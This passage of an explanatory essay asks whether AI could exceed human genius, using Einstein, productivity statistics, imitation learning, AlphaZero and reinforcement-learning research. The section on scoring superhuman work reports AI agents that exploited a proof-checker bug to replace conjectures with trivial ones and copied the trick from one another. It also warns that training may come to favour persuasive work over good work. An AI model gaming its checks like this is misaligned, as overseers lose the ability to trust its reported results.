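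The criteria for a good candidate can also change during the work. Gabora (2013) discusses Picasso's sketches for his painting *Guernica* and argues that each sketch affected how he judged the next, so he was not choosing from a fixed set of options. She concludes that blind variation and selective retention is the wrong framework for creativity. Her point at least undermines the assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Similarly, Ellis and Castro prove that when AI research systems show a model its earlier attempts, two runs with the same best score so far can have different chances of improving on it, because they reached that score by different routes.

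One defence is to treat representations as candidates too. Simonton describes a higher level of selection, in which a person who fails to find a useful analogy may turn to another method or let their mind wander. Ventura and Brown propose searching for short programs that produce good objects rather than for the objects themselves. In noughts and crosses, for example, eight rules are enough to guarantee at least a draw, although the game has 765 essentially different positions. Searching only short descriptions makes the space smaller, but it can still be very large, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits.

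A search for representations needs its own generator and pruner, and pruning is the harder task. It is easy to check whether an arrangement of dominoes covers a board, but a new set of concepts may look worse than the old one until someone has spent years working out its consequences. A pruner that rewards only immediate progress would reject it, and a generator trained on that pruner's output would stop proposing such ideas. Searching faster within the existing concepts would not fix this. The system would need either a pruner that could recognise a promising representation early or enough time to develop many unpromising ones.

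## What exceptional scientists show about small differences in ability

When a discovery takes many steps, someone with a slightly better chance at each step can be far more likely to complete it. Scientists' careers offer a partial check on this, because a few scientists achieve much more than colleagues who seem almost as able. Their small advantages may multiply, or they may make more attempts, choose better hypotheses, or happen to work on the right problem at the right time. How much an AI system would gain from being somewhat better than the best scientist depends on which of these explanations is right.

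Albert Einstein is the usual example. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in separate packets of energy, explained the random motion of small particles in a liquid, published the special theory of relativity and derived E = mc². Ten years later he completed general relativity, his theory of gravity.

### Small advantages that multiply

The physicist William Shockley counted the papers that researchers in large laboratories published. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others, a much larger difference than in how fast people run a mile. In a typical laboratory, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, according to Zener (1968). Output roughly followed a log-normal distribution,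 in which the logarithm of each person's output falls on a bell curve, so most people produce little and a few produce a great deal.

One of Shockley's explanations was that a paper requires several abilities at once. The ecologist Brian McGill lists them in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
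4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. submitting the paper to a journal
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

If p₁ is a researcher's chance of managing the first of the eight, p₂ the second, and so on, the researcher's rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. A researcher who is 50 per cent better than average at all eight publishes about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸). To publish fifty times as many as average, the researcher would need to be 63 per cent better at each.

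Suppose a project has eight stages and an average researcher has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each. That researcher completes one project in 256, while a researcher with a 75 per cent chance at each stage completes about one in ten. A system that never failed at any stage would complete every project, which is only about ten times as many as the better researcher. It could then achieve more only by starting more projects or choosing more important ones.

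In this model, a single weakness can also cancel many strengths. A system that was twice as good as a human researcher at seven of the abilities, but only a hundredth as good at finding a problem, would publish 1.28 times as much as the researcher. If a human partner who was twice as good as the researcher at finding problems chose them for the system, it would publish 256 times as much. Several of McGill's readers similarly point out that people can find collaborators to cover their weaknesses.

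The history of special relativity fits the idea that a discovery needs several abilities together. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the equations that convert one moving observer's measurements into another's. The physicist Michael Nielsen explains on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that Lorentz treated the "local time" in these equations as a mathematical device. Henri Poincaré seems to have understood that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in steady motion, but as late as 1909 he thought that some force squeezed moving objects. Einstein concluded that time and space themselves differ between observers. Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that Einstein dropped the ether, the medium thought to carry light, because nothing observable could reveal motion through it.

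Poincaré was one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, so more mathematical skill would probably not have helped him. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré "knew too much" and could not give up the older view. If so, an AI system could surpass Einstein's rivals by being better at one thing they did badly, without being much better at the rest.

Shockley's figures do not show that the abilities multiply. Entropic Thoughts' *Publish Your Observations!* points out that he offered the idea as speculation, alongside a different explanation. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, link log-normal output to a process in which people's output grows in proportion to what they have already accumulated. Researchers who do well early may attract more money, students and collaborators, which help them produce more. This could turn a small difference in ability,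 or none, into a large difference in output. In that case, an AI system would benefit mainly from the resources people gave it.

### More attempts or better ones

Under Simonton's equal-odds rule, if one paper in 100 becomes influential, a scientist who writes 300 can expect three influential papers and one who writes 100 can expect one. If the number of papers fully explained scientific achievement, developers could match any scientist's achievements by running enough copies of an AI with an ordinary scientist's ability.

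*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested a strict version of this idea on 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

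That suggests a large role for luck, so they first tried a model in which every paper draws its impact from the same distribution, whoever wrote it. The model failed. Physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have a more successful best paper, and the model could not reproduce this pattern. They therefore gave each physicist a constant, Q:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the individual paper, which follows the same distribution for everyone. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the best to get about 250 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30. Writing twice as many papers adds more than 50 citations to the first physicist's best paper but only seven to the second's.

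Luck still matters more than Q for any single paper. In the fitted model, the logarithm of luck, p, has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for about 18 per cent of the total. A physicist whose Q is in the top one in 1,000 gets about four times as many citations per paper as a typical physicist. A paper whose luck is in the top one in 1,000 gets about twenty times as many as a typical paper by the same person.

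These figures also show that more attempts can make up for lower quality. For a physicist who writes 100 papers, doubling Q would double the expected citations of the best one. Without that increase, the physicist would have to write roughly 860 papers to get the same result. That is close to impossible for a person, but a developer could run nine copies of an AI system. A modest advantage in quality is therefore less decisive for AI than for people, unless the copies all pursue the same ideas.

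Simonton's rule partly holds up in this test. Under the rule, the odds do not depend on output, but scientists may still differ in their odds for other reasons. In the physicists' data, the correlation between log Q and the log of the number of papers is about 0.34, so more productive physicists tended to write somewhat better-cited papers, though the link is weak.

Einstein's record is hard to explain if every physics paper has the same chance of being a landmark. If that chance were one in 1,000, a physicist who wrote twenty papers in a year would have about one chance in 200 million of producing four landmarks. Even among thousands of physicists over many decades, such a year would be unlikely. A constant Q also doesn't explain why Einstein's best work came so close together in 1905. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that the Q model captures differences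 between people but misses changes within a career. Einstein's later decades, which he spent on an unsuccessful unified theory, suggest that the same person can be far more productive at one time than another.

It is also unclear whether Q measures ability. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q was stable, since early and late values differed by no more than chance would explain for 95 per cent of the 823 physicists they checked. But they acknowledge that Q might reflect education, institution or other lasting advantages, and the mathematics would be the same. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) adds that in experimental markets for cultural products, people's influence on one another weakened the link between success and quality. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) notes that if everyone cites the paper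 that already has the most citations, citations can be far more unequal than scientific ability.

Simkin is even more sceptical. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he reports that a modified model in which scientists copy citations from other papers gives results similar to those that led to Q. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), he compared the physicists' Q with Nobel Prizes, using numbers he estimated from published graphs. Only five of the 25 physicists with the highest Q had won a Nobel Prize, and the correlation was 0.19. He concludes that any ability behind Q is closer to marketing than to making a better product.

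The correlation is low partly because the prizes are rare. Simkin estimates that there were 25 winners among about 2,900 physicists, so a random group of 25 would contain 0.2 winners on average. The 25 physicists with the highest Q included more than twenty times that number. This is good evidence that Q tracks something prize committees value, although the committees may also favour well-known people.

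### Choosing which theory to test

Yudkowsky argues that finding the right hypothesis takes much more work than confirming it. In his 2007 essay *Einstein’s Arrogance*, he measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A scientist needs about 27 bits to pick out the correct theory from 100 million equally likely ones. A test that only one wrong theory in a million can pass provides 20 bits, so about 100 of the theories would pass. Raising confidence in the right theory from 50 per cent to 99 per cent takes only about seven more bits, so roughly four-fifths of the evidence goes into finding it.

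Yudkowsky uses this to explain a famous remark Einstein made in 1919, when a journalist asked what he would do if observations of a solar eclipse contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein needed a great deal of evidence to arrive at the right equations, and that it would have been a strange coincidence if he had enough to notice the theory but too little to be confident in it.

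Most of that evidence came from other laws of physics. In *Einstein’s Speed*, from 2008, Yudkowsky describes how Einstein used them to narrow the possibilities. The main constraints were:

- Nothing could carry a signal faster than light, as special relativity required, yet Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance.
- An observer in a closed room should not be able to tell gravity from acceleration.
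- All objects fall at the same rate, which suggested that gravity is a kind of inertia and that a falling object follows the straightest path through curved spacetime.
- The theory had to conserve energy and momentum, and to agree with Newton wherever his laws worked.

These constraints pruned most theories before anyone had to test them. Other physicists knew the same facts, so Einstein's advantage was that he inferred more from them.

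Yudkowsky's essay originally claimed that Einstein reasoned for years without a mistake that data had to correct, but Yudkowsky later accepted a commenter's correction. From 1913 to 1915, Einstein gave up the requirement that his equations keep the same form in all systems of coordinates. He returned to it partly because his substitute theory predicted only half the observed anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Another commenter notes that Einstein also published a wrong prediction for how much the Sun bends starlight, and corrected it before any expedition managed to measure the bending. Einstein needed repeated attempts and at least one useful measurement, as well as good judgement.

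Another objection is that Einstein may have been lucky. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Einstein's Arrogance* observes that most theorists believe in their own theories and are wrong, so the one who is right may have had no better reasons than the rest. How likely a lucky guess is depends on how many theories were plausible. If a million theorists each guess at random among 100 million theories, the chance that any of them is right is about one per cent. If 1,000 theorists guess among 1,000 theories, the chance is 63 per cent. But the chance that at least one of those 1,000 is right about three separate problems, each with 1,000 possible theories, is only one in a million. Einstein's successes were not fully separate, since special relativity led him to general relativity, but luck alone is still a poor explanation for them.

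If Yudkowsky is right, a system slightly better at using evidence could need many fewer experiments. Each extra bit it extracts from existing data halves the number of theories left to test, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The gain would be largest in sciences where experiments are slow. However, a system can only extract information that the data contains. Astronomers predicted an unseen planet because Uranus was out of position, and they found Neptune. They later made the same kind of prediction to explain Mercury's position, but never found the planet, which they had named Vulcan. Nielsen thinks nobody could have known in advance which prediction was right, and that science needs people to pursue both possibilities.

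### Being in the right place

Different people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that a discovery becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both discovered natural selection in the mid-nineteenth century. By then geologists had shown that the Earth was very old, and collectors had brought back specimens from around the world. If the Earth had been thought young, evolution would have seemed impossible to anyone, however clever.

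If discoveries depend mainly on such conditions, a more capable system would make those discoveries only somewhat earlier. A brilliant biologist in 1700 would have had to do the geology first. The same may apply to AI in any field where progress depends on a measurement nobody has made.

The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 simultaneous discoveries in 1961 and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He suggested that other scientists may have been working on many of the discoveries credited to one person, but dropped their projects when a rival published first. Merton still thought individual ability mattered, because a genius does the work of many able people, each of whom would have made some of the discoveries. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, had taken part in at least 32 simultaneous discoveries, which he shared with about 30 other scientists in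 total. A superhuman AI system could similarly replace many scientists without discovering anything they would never have found.

Without Einstein, someone else might well have discovered special relativity within a few years, since Lorentz had the equations and Poincaré had most of the principles. Physicists might instead have kept the ether for much longer. Nielsen notes that Albert Michelson, whose experiments had failed to detect motion through the ether, believed in it until he died. Around 1940, physicists observed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly than they should if time is the same for everyone. That would have been a severe problem for Lorentz's interpretation, so physicists had a route to special relativity even without Einstein, though a slow one.

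Einstein's rival on general relativity was the mathematician David Hilbert, who began working on the theory after Einstein lectured on an unfinished version at Göttingen in the summer of 1915. Hilbert submitted a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin. Historians later found printer's proofs which suggest that Hilbert's first version did not contain those equations, though part of a page is missing and some scholars dispute the conclusion. Either way, Hilbert had started from Einstein's ideas about gravity and spacetime. His work shows that another person could complete the last step, but it is little evidence of who else would have taken the earlier ones.

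### The argument for rapid gains above genius level

The LessWrong post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) draws a prediction about AI from Einstein's career. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Einstein was slightly more able than the other leading physicists of his time.
2. He achieved much more than any of them.
3. Near his level, therefore, a small gain in ability brings a large gain in achievement.
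4. His brain did not need three times as much learning as theirs, so a small change in a brain's design can produce such a gain.
5. AI that reaches this level might therefore improve very quickly, even without helping to design its own successor.

The first premise depends on how ability is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the most able of 1.7 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1905, would lead the second most able by a little over two IQ points on average. That small gap supports the premise, but it is partly a product of the scale, because test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve. A commenter on the post doubts that the curve holds at the extreme. If a few people are far more able than a bell curve predicts, Einstein may have achieved much more simply because he was much more able.

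Achievement can also exaggerate differences in ability, because scientists give most of the credit to whoever is first. Suppose one physicist would solve a problem in ten years and another in ten and a half. The first gets all the credit, but the world has the answer only six months sooner. One commenter makes this objection by asking whether it is more likely that ability rises sharply at genius level or that a lead over everyone else only appears at the frontier. For an AI system, the time saved would be the better measure, and a small lead may save very little time.

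Einstein's work on light is the best evidence against this objection. Max Planck had introduced packets of energy in 1900 but did not conclude that light itself consisted of them. Einstein drew that conclusion in 1905, and almost no other physicist accepted it. Robert Millikan confirmed Einstein's predictions for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, yet in 1917 he still denied that the theory behind them had a sound basis. Most doubts ended only in 1923, after experiments by Arthur Compton. Nobody else was about to publish the same idea in 1906, so Einstein seems to have been many years ahead on this problem.

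Einstein's lead is only one case. The post mentions the mathematician John von Neumann as a second, but both men are famous because they achieved so much. A fair test would also count people of similar ability who achieved little, most of whom are missing from the historical record. In *Einstein’s Speed*, Yudkowsky guesses that anyone at the one-in-a-million level of general mental ability could be a potential world-class genius, which would mean at least six thousand potential Einsteins were alive in 2008. If he is right, most people with enough ability never produce work comparable to Einstein's, and the reason is something other than a small difference in intelligence.

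Commenters disagree about what that might be. One thinks the easier discoveries in physics have already been made, so an equally able person today would accomplish less. Another replies that Einstein was no better at mathematics than many colleagues and stood out for his imagination and willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. If those qualities are still rare, there may still be easy discoveries that nobody has looked for.

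The step from brains to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Evolution did not select people for theoretical physics. Yudkowsky himself writes in *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, that human brains adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat. A small genetic change might therefore bring out a talent for abstract reasoning that the ordinary brain leaves unused. A commenter on the 2024 post points out that AI developers already adjust their systems to do well at mathematics and abstract problems, so there may be fewer easy gains left. Another commenter agrees, and adds that von Neumann apparently envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. It looks more like the two men had different specialities than that they crossed the same threshold.

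Einstein's career gives some support to the claim that a scientist with a modest advantage in ability can solve certain problems many years before others would. It gives much less support to the prediction that an AI system's ability would jump suddenly during training, because such a jump depends on how AI learns rather than on how scientists differ.

### What very high test scorers achieve

Researchers can avoid the problem of choosing people after they become famous by testing children and following them into adulthood. The psychologist Lewis Terman began such a study in California in 1921 and selected about 1,500 children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who took the tests as boys and scored too low to join, both won one in physics.

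Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a group several times as likely as average to win them would usually produce none. The psychologist Russell Warne and colleagues ran simulations in 2020 and found Terman's result unsurprising for that reason. The result therefore doesn't prove that scores above a certain level do not matter, although it is sometimes taken that way. Terman's cases do show that a single childhood score can miss people who go on to do exceptional work.

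The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth used a better method. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test, which was hard enough to separate the top one per cent from one another. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2008 that within this top one per cent, those with higher mathematics scores were more likely as adults to publish scientific papers and hold patents, even when compared with people who had the same level of degree.

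These results are evidence against a threshold above which more ability brings no further advantage. But the advantages grow gradually across the top one per cent, without the sharp rise that the 2024 post predicts. The study has few people at the one-in-a-million level and none beyond the human range, where the post predicts the rapid gains will begin.

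## Whether learning from human work holds a system at human level

Training could hold AI near human level in particular, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and people decide what counts as a good answer. The argument for a ceiling near human level has three steps:

1. A model trained to reproduce human work acquires only the concepts that people already have.
2. Later training adjusts the model towards answers that people, or tests written by people, score as good, so it also acquires only human judgements of quality.
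3. A system with human concepts and human judgement can work faster than people and remember more, but it cannot have better ideas than they do.

This would be a ceiling on quality, and would leave room for Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner's abstraction barrier is a version of the first step. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because only an agent that has experiences can connect symbols with the physical world. On his view, a model can recombine the concepts in its training text but cannot add to them. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, treat this as an open question.

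Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern language model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only science from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Current models have the concept of force only because people worked it out from observations and wrote it down.

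No person could have passed this test either. General relativity came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and many people contributed mathematics and measurements in between. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did. The model's training text would include the work he built on, such as Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's results on falling bodies, but the thought experiment does not show what the model would do with it.

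Learning from human work gives a model no way to run experiments. Genewein and colleagues write that a system has to check new concepts against physical reality, which takes as long as the chemical reactions or biological processes involved. If that is the main obstacle, AI would improve only as fast as experimental science, but it would not stop at human level.

Some evidence suggests that a network can form a concept without an experiencing agent to supply it. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a neural network on ten million images from YouTube videos, none of them labelled, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces. But people already had the concept of a cat, so the experiment does not show that a network can find an important new concept.

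### Asking questions nobody has asked

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related argument in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He had always been an excellent student, but during his doctorate he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer any question a teacher might set, yet he struggled to doubt what he had learned. He thinks language models are students of this kind. Copernicus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun when nearly everything he could have read put the Earth at the centre, and a model trained to predict those texts would have learned to put it there too.

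A common reply to Wolf is "move 37", a surprising move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and that professionals came to admire. Wolf considers it an excellent answer to a question already contained in the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing a game as good as Go. Wolf also expected AI to find at least one proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said in advance that this would not count. The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute him, since most of them answer questions that people had asked.

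One of his own examples weakens the contrast. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for turning CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes. They combined a known mechanism with a known goal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that recombination can be creative, because many discoveries join existing facts in a way nobody had recognised. If so, a system limited to human concepts could still discover a great deal.

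Wolf also criticizes how developers currently train models. They want compliant assistants, and he calls the result "yes-men on servers", a phrase he repeated to Fortune (2025). He thinks models will not produce scientific revolutions until someone finds a way to reward them for questioning what they have learned, but his argument does not rule out that someone will.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models face a more permanent obstacle. He divides reasoning into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from premises) and abduction (proposing new premises that would explain something). He thinks language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His example is the principle behind general relativity, that gravity and acceleration feel the same. Little relevant data existed,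 and Einstein could not deduce the principle because it was itself a premise. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Zahavy holds that Einstein reached it by simulating physical sensation in a thought experiment.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck's idea of packets of energy required no imagined bodily experience, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that such leaps depend on sensation. They do not conclude that language models can make these leaps, because they suspect that a system will revise its beliefs only if its errors have physical consequences for it, and that a model with fixed parameters faces none. Training does change a model in response to errors, though, so their objection is strongest against a model that has finished learning.

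Experiments have tested whether AI models can do parts of what Einstein did. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) examined whether models would abandon their usual answer to a problem when the stated constraints ruled it out, and several did. But the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which ones mattered.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the problem. The names were visible in one version of the test and disguised in another. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

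| Episode | Names visible | Names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five episodes | 87% | 48% |

The model seems to have memorised which theory won. Relativity was the exception because its formula is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed. The test covered five episodes and one fairly small model, so a larger model might do better. But *InquiTree* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested AI agents on problems drawn from 30 research papers. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended.

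*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) presents a theory that links discovery to language models' known tendency to state falsehoods. In this theory, discoveries are among the conjectures that the training data makes more plausible than noise but does not settle. A model must produce such conjectures to discover anything, but it will also produce false ones, and the training data limits what proportion are false. Training that discourages every unsupported claim could therefore make a model more reliable but less inventive.

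### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting human text, which is what GPTs are trained to do, can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to choose two prime numbers and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after they have seen the outcome of the experiment, but a perfect predictor of that section would have to predict the outcome without seeing the experiment.

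The training target is therefore far above human level, and nothing in it limits a model to the writers' own ability. A real model may still fall short of the target. Lines that require factoring are rare, so getting them wrong adds very little to a model's training loss, and the model may never learn to do better. Even a model that had learned to predict experimental results might not use that ability when writing. If its prompt looked like the start of a mediocre paper, the most likely continuation would be mediocre too, and developers would need further training to bring out the ability.

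### How a model can outplay its teachers

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. They trained small models on moves from human chess games on the website Lichess, limiting each model's training data to players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

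The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, in effect taking a majority vote among the players it learned from.

Suppose that in a typical position each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of four worse moves, each 15 per cent of the time. Over 40 such positions, a player finds the best move 16 times on average. Because the players' mistakes are spread over four moves, the best move is still the most common choice in every position. A model that learns from their games and always plays the most common choice therefore finds the best move all 40 times.

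The method fails when many people make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall into a particular trap, the model falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not clearly surpass those players, and attributed this to a lack of variety in its data. All three models were far weaker than the best human players.

Averaging experts' answers is unlikely to produce a scientific revolution, because a new theory begins with one supporter. In 1905, for example, a majority vote among physicists would have supported the existence of the ether. Averaging could make a system more reliable than the typical expert wherever experts' errors differ, but its answers would still be ones that many experts already give.

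In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Natalie Abreu and colleagues described two other ways a model can surpass the people it learns from. It can follow different people on different subjects, taking its chemistry from chemists and its law from lawyers, which would let it match the best individual on every task. It can also combine facts that no single person knew together, which could take it further, though still with existing concepts. Abreu's team demonstrated both effects with simulated experts, so their size in real models is uncertain.

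### Learning without human examples

In some domains, a system can avoid the limit altogether, as AlphaZero did by learning chess, shogi and Go from the rules and its own games. DeepMind had already compared this approach with imitation in 2017, using a Go program called AlphaGo Zero. It trained one network on human experts' games and another only through self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network beat it at Go within a day of training.

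The self-taught programs also formed concepts that people lacked. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for them in AlphaZero's chess network:

1. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that influenced its choice of moves.
2. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.
3. They chose chess positions that illustrated each pattern.
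4. Four top grandmasters tried some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions.

All four grandmasters did better after being taught AlphaZero's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes the result to mean that the concepts were alien but learnable. The study had only four players and no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The result still counts against a strong version of the abstraction barrier, since AlphaZero found useful ideas without human games or experience of the physical world.

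Part of Lerchner's argument still holds, because chess comes with its symbols already defined. People decided what a bishop is and what counts as winning. A physicist has to decide which features of the world to represent with symbols, and AlphaZero never faced that problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Language models learn first from human text and then by reinforcement, so they lie somewhere between a pure imitator and AlphaZero. Researchers disagree about whether the second stage creates new abilities or only makes the model succeed more often at tasks the base model could already do occasionally.

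They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, a tester collects n answers, counts the c correct ones, and calculates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. If 4 of 200 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2 per cent and pass@50 is about 69 per cent.

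Imagine a base model with a 2 per cent chance on each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. The average pass@k over the ten problems would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model scores far better on one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this pattern in several open models, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend that range.

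One reply is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they examined. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if a grading model also accepted the reasoning, and by this measure the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

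Longer training may also change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of simple operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences that it had never practised. However, Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning sometimes reached new solutions but usually lost more old ones than it gained.

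AlphaZero suggests that training can take a system past human level even if it only makes rare successes more common. Its first network moved almost at random, and random moves have a minute chance of making up a perfect game. With enough attempts, the untrained network would therefore have had a perfect pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By that measure, training added no new ability, yet it produced a player stronger than any person.

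In practice, a model can't learn from successes that are too rare to occur during training. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts and training allows 100 attempts, the chance of getting even one success to reward is about 1 in 10,000. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, provided that each level of difficulty prepares the model for the next. AlphaZero got this progression automatically because it played against itself, so its opponent was always exactly as good as it was.

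### Scoring work that no person can judge

Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond its human examples only if the scoring is more reliable than human judgement, as it can be in chess and formal proof. If people grade the system's theories in physics or plans for a government, training will favour whatever the graders find convincing. Once they can no longer tell good work from merely persuasive work, further training may only make the work more persuasive.

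Genewein and colleagues describe a wider evaluation problem. Developers need scores that cover general ability, work above human level and keep up with a fast-improving system. Automatic tests have flaws, and a capable system under pressure to score well tends to find them. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

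A model can sometimes surpass the flawed grader that trains it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, because the answers were enough to show it what the task was and it could already do that task better. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is closer to what a human grader of superhuman work would have to do.

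Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could create new tests automatically, for example by having systems compete or set problems for one another. They also suggest that developers could score systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though such scores are rare and slow to arrive. Observations can then verify the results, as they did for general relativity. In 1919, astronomers only had to measure how far the Sun bent starlight, which they could do without being able to invent the theory.

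### Thinking in the background

The writer Gwern suspects that models lack both the right training and some of the conditions for originality. A model in use is normally frozen, so it cannot learn from its own work. *LLM Daydreaming* compares it to a person who cannot form new memories, and Gwern knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. People also keep thinking when they have no task, while a model does nothing until someone gives it a prompt.

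Gwern's remedy is a continual loop that follows the generate-and-prune model:

1. The system picks two concepts at random from its memory.
2. A generator looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores the best results, which become material for later combinations.

This addresses Wolf's complaint because nobody has to ask the system a question. Nearly all the combinations would be worthless, and Gwern guesses that the extra thinking could cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use. He calls this cost the "daydreaming tax". Most users would refuse to pay it, but developers might pay it to train the next model on the results.

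The critic is the weak point. A memory of one million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs, so if the critic wrongly accepts one bad idea in 1,000, it will pass about 500 million of them. A critic trained on human judgements may also reject ideas that contradict the textbooks, as most of Copernicus's readers rejected his. Gwern acknowledges that the loop could reinforce its own errors and may need outside review.

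### The Einstein test

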